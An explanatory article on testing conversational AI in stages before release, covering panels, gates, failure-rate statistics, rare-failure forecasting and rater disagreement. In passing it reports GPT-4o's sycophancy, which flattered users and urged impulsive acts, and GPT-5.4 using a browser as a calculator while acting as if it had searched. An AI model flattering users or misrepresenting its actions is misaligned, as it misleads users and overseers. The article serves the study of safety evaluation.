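# Testing conversational AI with a fixed panel of people before wider and real-world deployment

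## What staged testing with people is

A conversational AI system is a program that answers people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Examples include customer-service chatbots, telephone timetable services and general assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers run many automatic checks on such a system, some of which use a second program to simulate the user. In their survey of the field, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) report that a system tuned to one simulated user may work badly with another, or with real people, and that judging its quality reliably often requires human users.

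Staged testing introduces a system to people gradually. A small fixed panel tries it first, then its developers and their colleagues, then outside users in a study, and finally the public. At each stage, more people use the system and fewer supervisors watch each conversation. The stages are separated by gates. A gate is a decision to continue, repeat the stage or stop, based on conditions the developer wrote down beforehand. Testers look mainly for serious failures, which are conversations that meet a definition of harm set before the test, such as one in which the system advises someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine.

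### The four stages

A fixed panel is a small group of chosen people, usually between a handful and a few dozen, who test successive versions of the same system. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a panel of five for a chatbot that answers railway engineers' questions. The five rated its answers to a prepared set of questions and then asked questions of their own. They could compare the chatbot's answers to the prepared questions with answers another group had entered in advance, and in doubtful cases they checked the technical specification. After each of two rounds, they submitted a report of faults and requested changes, which the developers used to modify the chatbot. The project released three versions in all.

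Panel members take part for a fee or because the tool is meant for their line of work. The developers can read every conversation because there are so few. A harmful reply does little damage because members know the system is unfinished and have no reason to act on it. Returning members can also check whether a fault reported in one round is gone by the next. The drawback is panel conditioning, in which earlier participation changes how members behave or judge the system.

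In developer testing, the people who build a system and other staff of their organisation use it before outsiders see it. They do this as part of their jobs, and the group can range from a few colleagues to a whole company. Some staff use the system for their daily work, while others do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. In *Empathic Prompting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that takes non-verbal cues into account, the testers were psychologists and researchers from the same laboratory who had not helped to build the system. They gave structured feedback on its performance, the flow of the conversation and its ease of use. The team started with these testers for ethical reasons, to check that the system worked as intended and that the team could manage its outputs before any outsider used it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes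 a less structured practice, in which experienced model designers spend a lot of time with each new model and judge whether its manner feels right.

Staff know that the system makes mistakes, and the organisation can switch it off. These safeguards may be enough for a chatbot that only produces text, but a system that can also operate computers may do damage however well its users understand it. Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before most of its staff could use an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal infrastructure.

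Outside users have no tie to the developer and join a study or closed trial by invitation, usually in the tens or hundreds. They take part for a fee, out of curiosity or for early access, and researchers normally set their tasks. Gao and colleagues point out that recruiting many people for a long time is slow and expensive, so studies stay small, often too small to distinguish two similar systems.

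Supervision can be very close at this stage. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Earlier studies had used trained actors as patients. In this one, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before they saw a doctor. A physician followed each chat live on a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons: immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, marked distress over the conversation, potential for clinical harm, or the patient's request to stop. Afterwards, the same physician reviewed the chat with the patient and corrected errors. Although the patients had real complaints, as members of the public do, the researchers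 selected them, excluded pregnant patients and mental-health complaints, and had a doctor watching throughout, so the study still counts as testing with outside users.

Field deployment is use by people with their own needs rather than tasks set by a study. These users may number thousands or many millions, and nobody reads most of their conversations as they happen, so the developer relies on automatic filters, logs, complaints and counts of approving or disapproving clicks. Gao and colleagues consider measurements on such users more reliable than measurements on recruited ones, because the tasks are real, but they note the risk of bad experiences and disrupted service. A developer can limit that risk by giving a new version to a small share of users first, as OpenAI does, or by launching without publicity, as Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) describes for a British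 government chatbot. If something still goes wrong, the developer can roll back to the earlier version, though some users will already have read the harmful replies.

### The gate

Suppose a bank wants to move a chatbot from a panel of 12 people to 200 invited customers. It defines a serious failure as a reply that discloses another customer's data or tells the user to send money to an unknown account. Before the panel begins, the bank writes down the gate's conditions. It will go on to the invited customers if 300 panel conversations contain no serious failures and at most six wrong answers about fees. It will repair the chatbot and repeat the panel stage if there is one serious failure or more than six wrong answers, and it will end the project if there are two serious failures.

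King, Banks and colleagues (2026), in *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, built a gate of this kind for a chatbot that helps people stop smoking. A different language model wrote 100 on-topic questions and 50 off-topic ones, and three experts judged the replies independently. To pass, the chatbot could have no more than 5% of its replies flagged by two or more experts, and the experts had to agree closely enough for their judgements to count as reliable. Any one expert could refer a severe safety error to the project's leaders, even if the other two disagreed. After a failed round, the team was to revise the chatbot and, as a rule, test it on new questions, because a chatbot revised to fix its answers to the old questions might do well only on those.

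The English version passed, with three of 100 on-topic replies and two of 50 off-topic replies flagged. In Spanish only 68 of 100 replies were acceptable, and the experts agreed poorly about which ones. The team stopped there and sent the Spanish version back for revision. This is useful evidence that a gate can stop a version from advancing, but the test was narrow, since the experts judged replies to prepared questions and no smoker took part. King and colleagues treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

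Writing the conditions down beforehand matters most when the evidence conflicts. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o was slightly off, while a small trial with users had gone well. OpenAI's conditions for release did not include a test for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). It relied on the trial results and released the new version, then began rolling it back three days after the release was complete.

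### Why developers test in stages

One reason to test in stages is that it gives the developer a chance to find a fault while few people are exposed to it. If a system seriously fails one user in 100, a panel of ten people will most likely see no failures, while a release to a million people will cause about 10,000. However, a panel small enough to be likely to avoid a rare fault is also too small to reveal it reliably.

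The other reason usually given is that faults take less effort to fix early. This is a long-held belief in software engineering, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of it to a 1981 textbook and related works, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. They also examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late repairs did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. The belief may still hold for certain kinds of project, because some older studies did find steep increases and all 171 projects used the same development method, which the employer of two of the researchers promotes.

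When a problem in a conversational system is found late, the effort of repairing it matters less than the harm to users before the repair. OpenAI's full rollback took around 24 hours. Limiting users' exposure therefore seems a sounder argument for staged testing than saving repair effort.

Neither argument determines the order of the stages. Many programmes test with staff before any panel. The British government's chatbot, for example, went through three internal phases before a dozen users tried it, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Other programmes stop partway. Anthropic moved Claude Mythos Preview from its staff to a small number of partner organisations and decided against general release.

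### The CSELT trials

Testing in steps is older than today's chatbots, and an early example used yet another order. In March 1993 the Turin telecommunications laboratory CSELT paid 20 people who had never used a computerised telephone service to ask a machine about Italian train times. In May, 15 members of CSELT's own staff did the same. Danieli and Gerbino published the results in 1995 in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*. Each participant sat alone in a room with pictures showing which journey to ask about, and tried two versions of the program that steered the dialogue. The more cautious version made callers confirm each item with a yes or no.

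| Version | Successful dialogues, novices | Successful dialogues, staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 77.6% | 96.6% |
| Less cautious | 51.0% | 83.3% |

Danieli and Gerbino link the staff's better results to more cooperative callers and better speech recognition. The groups were small and also differed in age and sex, so the exact size of the gap means little. Its direction still matters, because a laboratory that had tested the system only on its own staff would have greatly overestimated how well it worked for newcomers.

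Albesano, Baggia and colleagues reported the large trial in *DIALOGOS* (1996). They recruited 493 people from all over Italy and collected 1,363 dialogues, of which 71.7% succeeded. They say the earlier tests used a previous version of the system. Since then, the vocabulary had grown from about 800 words to 3,471 and the speech recogniser had changed. Comparing the earlier 77.6% with 71.7% therefore does not measure transfer, the degree to which a result at one stage holds at the next.

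In the 1996 trial, people asked about a prescribed journey in their first call and chose the cities themselves in their third. Failures that were the system's fault rose from 12.5% to 16.8% of dialogues, partly because callers now named cities missing from the database. Albesano and colleagues concluded that realistic evaluation would need real users instead of set scenarios.

They nevertheless called their study a field trial. People did call from homes, telephone boxes and noisy streets, but they were recruits carrying out an assignment. The term is still used this way. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies "field testing" to sessions in which testers follow set scenarios, under what its evaluation plan calls "pseudo-real world conditions". Readers of a field test report therefore have to check who chose the tasks and why the users took part.

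### Three meanings of "safe"

A developer who reports that a system passed testing and is safe may mean that testers saw no serious failure, that the failure rate is below a stated level, or that using the system does not harm people. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A report that no serious failure was seen describes only what happened in one test. In the AMIE study, seven physicians supervised 100 conversations and never had to stop one on any of the four grounds for doing so. The AI may still have made errors too mild to justify an interruption, and the result does not cover the patients whom the researchers excluded.

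A claim about the failure rate also covers conversations that nobody has seen yet. The failure rate is the share of conversations, or of users, in which a serious failure occurs. If 100 people hold ten conversations each and ten of those people each encounter one failure, the rate is 1% of conversations but 10% of users. The limit that King and colleagues set counts single replies instead, and includes breaches of project policy that endanger nobody. It also applies to the sample rather than to the true rate. A chatbot whose true rate of flagged replies was 6% would still produce three or fewer in 100 independent trials about one time in seven, so a result of 3% does not establish that the true rate is under 5%.

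Transcripts only partly show whether using a chatbot harms people. Someone may come to depend on one over months without any single conversation counting as a serious failure, and a bad reply may do no harm because somebody catches it, as the doctor at the Boston clinic could. To establish whether use causes harm, researchers have to follow users after the conversation and compare them with similar people who did not use the system. Brodeur and colleagues went back to the patients' charts after eight weeks to check the diagnoses, but every patient had used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. Users' approval cannot replace this evidence, since the people in OpenAI's small trial liked the version of GPT-4o that the company soon withdrew for reinforcing negative emotions and urging impulsive actions.

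## What a given number of people and conversations can show

How strong a claim about the failure rate a test can support depends on how many conversations the testers saw. Suppose a system fails seriously in a share p of conversations, and the outcome of one conversation has no bearing on any other. A single conversation passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, and n conversations all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

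1 − (1 − p)^n

A panel of 30 people who each hold 20 conversations produces 600 conversations. If the system fails in one conversation in 100, the panel has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one failure. The chance drops to 45% if the system fails in one in 1,000, and to 0.6% if it fails in one in 100,000.

### The bound after a clean test

If the 600 conversations produce no serious failure, the true failure rate may still be above zero, but a very high rate would make a clean result unlikely. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate p that would give a clean result in n conversations with 5% probability, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". For 600 clean conversations, the bound is 0.5%, or 5,000 serious failures per million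 conversations.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their operations. It works well for samples above 30. For the 100 supervised conversations in the AMIE study, it gives an upper bound of 3% on the share in which a doctor would have had to step in, among patients like those the researchers admitted. For the imaginary bank that moves on after 300 clean panel conversations, the upper bound is 1%. A chatbot that discloses customers' data in one conversation in 200 would still have a 22% chance of passing the bank's test.

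The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.5%, at least 95% of tests like this one would have shown a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.5%, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test. The upper bound of 5,000 failures per million conversations is also not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious upper bounds in later calculations can backfire. For example, a developer who treats the bounds as failure rates will conclude that a version with 600 failure-free conversations is ten times as dangerous as one with 6,000, even though neither has failed.

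The paper recommends combining the test result with what is already known about the system, expressed as a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate before the test). The choice of prior matters a lot when there are no failures. After 600 conversations without a failure, a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an expected rate of about 1,660 failures per million conversations. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who assume no prior knowledge, gives about 830.

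Drug safety has the same difficulty. Regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to estimate the frequency of side effects discovered only after a medicine went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can overstate how common some side effects are.

### Thirty people are not 600 people

The calculation so far assumes that the 600 conversations came from 600 unrelated people. But a panel member tends to return to the same subjects and phrase things the same way, so the 20th conversation with one person adds less information than the first with someone new.

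Medical researchers have a standard correction for this, because their trials often recruit whole clinics whose patients resemble each other. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines the intra-cluster correlation as ρ = b / (b + w), where b is the variance between clusters and w the variance within them. On a panel, each member is a cluster. With m conversations per member, the design effect is

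1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of conversations by it gives the effective sample size. With 20 conversations per member and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 600 conversations are then worth about 207 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.5% to about 1.45%, or 14,500 per million.

| Correlation within a person | Design effect | Effective conversations | Bound after no failures |
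| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 504 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 207 | 1.45% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 57 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 10% |

The 0.1 is an illustration. A test with no failures cannot supply the real figure, because there is no variation to divide between and within people. A developer would have to estimate it from a more common fault, such as wrong answers about fees, and assume that serious failures cluster to a similar degree. The correction is also only approximate for very rare events. As the number of conversations per person grows, the effective sample approaches the number of people divided by the correlation, ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, thirty people can never provide more information than 300 independent conversations, however many conversations they have, so the bound never falls below 1%.

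Automatic tests of language models have a similar problem, with repeated answers to one question instead of repeated conversations with one person. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). Citing that work, *evalci* (2026) reports that correctly clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones, which corresponds to a design effect above nine. A 2026 analysis by Messing, summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If researchers analyse human panels with as little care, their published bounds are probably too optimistic by a similar margin.

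Some faults depend almost entirely on who is talking. Suppose one person in 1,000 triggers a fault, perhaps because she writes in a dialect that the system misreads. The probability that a panel of 30 includes such a person is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. If the panel doesn't include one, more conversations with the same people will never reveal the fault. With 1,000 outside users the probability rises to 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 users.

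This is why it matters whether a failure rate counts conversations or users. If none of 30 panel members encounters a serious failure, the upper bound on the share of users who would encounter one is about 10%, even if the bound for conversations is 0.5%. Both bounds hold only if the panel resembles the eventual users, which is doubtful when the developer chose its members.

### Comparing versions

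A fixed panel is much better at showing whether a new version improves on the last one. Let each member give each version a score. Call the variance of scores across members σ², and call the correlation between one member's scores for the two versions r. The variance of a single member's difference is σ² + σ² − 2rσ², so the average difference over n members has variance

2σ²(1 − r)/n

If two separate groups of n people each scored one version, the difference between their mean scores would have a variance of 2σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of individual scores. Having the same n people score both versions gives a smaller variance when r, the correlation between a member's two scores, is positive. For example, a strict member marks both versions down, and the strictness cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

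Suppose the 30 members use a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.75 between members' two sets of scores. The standard error of the difference is then 0.155 points, compared with 0.31 for two separate groups of 30. To match the panel's precision, the developer would need 120 people in each group, or 240 people instead of 30. If the correlation is near zero because members' scores mostly reflect their mood, the panel has no such advantage.

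The same method works with a fixed set of questions, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends comparing two models question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that researchers can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments if they pair the results and average over repeated answers.

Pairing helps with ratings and common faults but hardly at all with rare ones. If neither version fails seriously in 600 conversations, every paired difference in serious failures is zero, and the developer still can't tell which version is safer. Panel conditioning can also distort the comparison.

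### Tuning to the panel

The more often a developer revises a system in response to one panel, the less the panel's results show about how well the system would do with other people. Part of the reason is chance. On the figures above, if the developer makes ten equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that version will score about 0.17 points above the average of the ten from noise alone.

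The other part is a real improvement that applies to too few people. A chatbot might fail seriously in 2% of public conversations, with a fifth of those failures on subjects the panel likes to raise. If the developer repairs every failure the panel reports, the panel might then have 600 conversations without a serious failure. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.5%, but the public rate would only have fallen to 1.6%. The bound is too low because the conversations are no longer a fresh sample. Using new questions after each revision, as in the gate for the stop-smoking chatbot, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if the same people still supply the judgements.

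To check whether a system has been over-fitted to its panel, developers usually test it with a second panel that had no part in the tuning. They use this panel only once, after the system is finished. If its findings lead to another revision, the second panel has become part of the tuning too, and the next check needs new people. Similarly, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, a set of 2,700 hard academic questions, has additional private questions for checking whether models have over-fitted to the public ones.

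A small second panel, however, cannot reliably detect an inflation of 0.17 points, because the difference between two panels of 30 has a standard error of 0.31. It seems better to have the new panel try both the first version and the final one. That gives a paired estimate of the improvement, based on people the system was not tuned to. Serious failures have no score to pair, so the bound on their rate should come from the second panel's conversations, without adding those from the first panel.

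### Two faults through three stages

Larger test stages catch some of the faults a panel misses. Suppose a system has two faults, one that appears in 1 in 1,000 conversations and another that appears in 1 in 100,000. The panel has 600 conversations with the system, staff have 2,000 and outside users have 5,000.

| Stage | Conversations | Fault at 1 in 1,000 stays hidden | Fault at 1 in 100,000 stays hidden |
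| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel | 600 | 55% | 99.4% |
| Staff | 2,000 | 13.5% | 98.0% |
| Outside users | 5,000 | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| All three | 7,600 | 0.05% | 92.7% |

The more common fault will probably get past the panel, but it has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching the public undetected, so the staged scheme works well against faults like this. The rarer fault has about a 93% chance of reaching the public, where it should appear about ten times in the first million conversations.

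That last figure is the number of conversations multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation to translate test results into expected failures, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in how many failures to expect. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent in deployment, simply because of the scale of use.

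Testing more people lowers the bound on the failure rate slowly. Bounding the rate at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure, and bounding it at one in a billion takes about three billion. A developer can combine conversations from different test stages only if the system stayed the same throughout. In that case, 7,600 failure-free conversations give a bound of about 395 per million. If the system was repaired between stages, the earlier conversations tested a different version and can't be included.

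### Assumptions behind the figures

All of this arithmetic assumes that conversations are independent, that people will keep using the system in the same way, and that testers recognise every failure. The design effect corrects for the same people coming back, but not for thousands of users copying a trick for getting round the safeguards that one user has posted online.

The failure rate p depends on the mix of conversations as well as on the system, so it can change between the panel and public use even if the system stays the same. Suppose serious failures occur only when people ask about medicines, and such questions make up one panel conversation in 100 but one public conversation in 20. The public rate is then five times the panel's. Unlike the error from a small sample, this gap does not shrink as the panel grows.

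Missed failures similarly weaken the evidence. If reviewers recognise a share s of the serious failures, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − sp)^n and the bound rises to 3/(sn). If reviewers miss half of the serious failures, 600 conversations in which they find none give a bound of 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" report to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

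The expected number of failures in deployment also depends on the written definition of failure, so a bound means little without the definition next to it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* counted failures in three ways. The strictest count included only harmful replies, a wider one added replies in which the model failed to refuse, and the widest also added gibberish.

Many developers now use a second language model to recognise failures, which makes large samples cheap to check but adds the judge's own errors. Feng and colleagues' 2026 work, which *A Calibrated Instrument* also summarises, offers a way to correct for those errors when a developer wants to certify that failures are rarer than a set limit.

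### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The formula for detection also gives the chance that a single user will encounter an error over time. If a system answered 97% of questions correctly and its errors were independent, a person who asked four questions would have an 11.5% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and a person who asked 20 would have a 46% chance.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how large this gap is for current models. Its test has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four, each built around one original prompt. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on the prompts repeatedly and compared the success rate on a single try with success across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

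The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Given several tries, they solved every family at least once. When they had to be right consistently, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, a difference that would be almost invisible to a tester who tried each question only once.

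Each original prompt was included only if at least one of five models failed on it, so the set leans towards known weaknesses and these are not failure rates for ordinary use. Of the errors, 73% involved visual perception, so somebody who uploads pictures all day will meet many more errors than the average, and somebody who only types will meet fewer. Errors are therefore correlated within each person, as in the panel example.

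A system that replies well to a message may reply badly to the same message the next time, so testers can benefit from saving what panel members typed and running it again.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a model would produce a harmful behaviour if given the same request many times. The paper calls this rate the request's elicitation probability and bases its forecasts on it. An ordinary test records only whether a reply was harmful, so a request with a probability of one in 10,000 may look as safe as one with a probability of one in a billion if each is tried once, although the first is far more likely to produce the behaviour.

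Jones and colleagues rank the test requests by elicitation probability and examine how fast the highest values rise as the sample grows. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that in the upper tail the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

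Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If the line holds, it halves again with each further tenfold increase, to 10^−2 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the riskiest in 100,000. A test with 1,000 requests would very probably have shown no failure, but the forecast for 100,000 is that at least one request will produce a failure in one of every ten tries.

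To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For the riskiest request, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 86% were when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

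This forecast is impressive but imprecise. The average error across settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Most of the experiments also measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, predictions of whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

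Jones and colleagues' largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as their sample, but moving from a panel to the public may increase the number of requests by far more. The study's test and deployment requests also came from the same source, so it did not examine changes in use between testing and deployment.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why such forecasts go wrong. Part of the error is sampling noise, and part arises when the tail curves away from the straight line. The worst case for safety is when the test sample happens to lack a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment, because the line then describes only the other inputs and the forecast is too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, the forecast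 was too low for all eleven language models.

This is the same problem as a panel of 30 that lacks the one person in 1,000. Repeated sampling can extract more information from the messages that members typed, but it cannot supply a message that none of them would have thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

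*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which harm estimates on 30% of a set of queries reliably predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70%. But all 7,725 queries were paraphrases of the same 309, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, so it is hard to infer much about a public launch from this result.

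Other researchers steer the test towards failures and then correct for the steering. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten leads to a somewhat bad reply, one in ten of those to a worse reply and one in ten of those to a severe one, the severe reply has a probability of one in 1,000, but estimating each step takes only a modest number of prompts. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested for excessively long and repetitive replies, using prompts from a mathematical construction. They say that the probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

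*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tested new models on conversations that users had held with an earlier model. The team cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same count on real conversations with the new model. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

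When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. It was less accurate on exact rates, and overall did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to come from differences between the simulated and real technical environments, which the researchers think they can fix.

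Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. Even so, it is risky to assume that use stays unchanged, since a rate measured in one month may not hold in another.

A first-time developer has no earlier conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute, and the predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to be useful for common problems, but the rarest ones still require very large samples. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and ruling out a rate that high at 95% confidence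 would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

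## Ratings from a fixed panel

To calculate a failure rate, somebody has to decide which conversations were serious failures. On a fixed panel, the members decide, and they often disagree.

### How a panel works

Panel members can talk to the system themselves or rate transcripts of other people's conversations with it. When members talk to the system, researchers can see what people type without a script. Transcripts let every member judge the same conversation, so researchers can measure whether they agree.

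Before recruiting a panel, a team has to decide which differences between people are likely to matter. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Americans of different backgrounds see the same dangers in a chatbot's replies. The researchers crossed three age groups with four ethnic groups and tried to recruit equal numbers for each of the 12 combinations. All 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations, whereas most rating projects at the time used three to five raters per conversation. A panel of 30 divided the same way would have only two or three people in each group, too few to draw conclusions about that group. A small panel therefore has to focus on the one or two differences that matter most for its product.

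Members then learn the definition of a serious failure, rate some practice transcripts and compare their answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute session of this kind. The psychiatrists then worked alone, because raters who keep conferring no longer judge independently.

The developer also has to choose between set tasks and free conversation. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) let 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to pairs of models about anything they liked. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time when asked which model did better overall, and 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the vagueness of the category, but another reason is probably that an ordinary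 chat about recipes gives neither model much opportunity to be unsafe. The people who held the DICES conversations had been told to provoke the chatbot, and about a third of the ratings were "unsafe". A safety panel probably needs some set tasks on dangerous subjects, even though free conversation is more natural.

Members who know which version is new may look for improvements, so the developer hides the names. Petrova and colleagues showed two unnamed models side by side and sent each message to both, so that neither got an easier conversation. With this design, however, a follow-up question may suit one model's reply and make little sense after the other's. If members instead try the versions one after the other, half should start with the old version and half with the new one, so that any advantage of coming first or second cancels out in the average.

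A yes-or-no question is enough for counting serious failures, but a scale with more points can show small improvements. The wording of the question also affects the ratings. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, raters judged both how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it. Demographic groups differed less on the second question. A developer who asks members to guess other people's reactions will therefore miss some of the differences the panel was recruited to find.

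Some harms fit none of the prepared questions. Aroyo and colleagues gave every question an "other" option for this reason, and a panel can add a free-text box and a person members can contact immediately. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 50 risks that mainly affect older people, drawn from 1,000 forum posts about elder care, 25 reports of incidents involving AI, and earlier interview studies. One example is a reply that explains how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, which is harmless to most users but could lead a frail person to fall. A questionnaire about hate speech and violence would miss this, but if a panel member reports it in the free-text box, the developer can add a question about it in the next round.

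### Experts, intended users and the general public

Experts can recognise dangers that a layperson would overlook, such as a wrong dose. Intended users know what confuses them and what they would do with a reply. Members of the public are the easiest to recruit in large numbers, but they may know little about the dangers or the intended users.

The choice of raters can change the measured failure rate a great deal. In the DICES data, Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority vote on 34% of 350 conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The reverse happened in 4%, so the failure rate would be 26 percentage points higher using the experts' labels. The experts also write the guidelines for raters and may have been applying company policy more strictly than most people would, so the difference doesn't show that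 the public was wrong.

*Welzijn.AI* (van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit, 2025) describes a Dutch project that consulted both professionals and intended users about a voice chatbot. The chatbot asks elderly people about their mobility, mood and daily activities so that carers can notice a decline. The team first interviewed six professionals, including a GP and a clinical psychologist. Most thought the system could reduce loneliness, and several worried about privacy. Four people then attended a design session, where they divided 100 imaginary dollars among possible requirements. The participant who represented developers gave nothing to an on-off button, while others gave it much more. Finally, 20 nursing-home residents with an average age of 83 looked at a static mock-up of the screen. Of their answers, 59% expressed trust in the system, but only 44% indicated that they found it comprehensible.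 They ranked empathy first among seven social traits and transparency sixth.

Van Dijk and colleagues explain that they had to choose between developers' and researchers' standards. Developers want small, quick panels because each design change calls for another round of feedback. Researchers usually expect an experiment with a large and diverse sample, a protocol and an ethical review. The team chose quick panels and held no separate ethical review. That seems reasonable for finding out that older people don't understand the icons. However, the residents only looked at example conversations and didn't talk to the chatbot themselves. Their trust was based on those examples, and the panels provide no evidence about how often the chatbot fails.

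### Do clinicians agree about safety?

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated test, built by the mental-health company Spring Health, of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. One language model plays the user and another scores the conversation with a scoring guide that clinicians helped to write. To check the scores, the company had 15 licensed clinicians rate some of the simulated conversations, with at least three clinicians on each. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. On whether the chatbot had taken appropriate action, their ratings matched in only 36% of comparisons. Belli and colleagues blame the disagreement on limited training and unclear differences between the response options.

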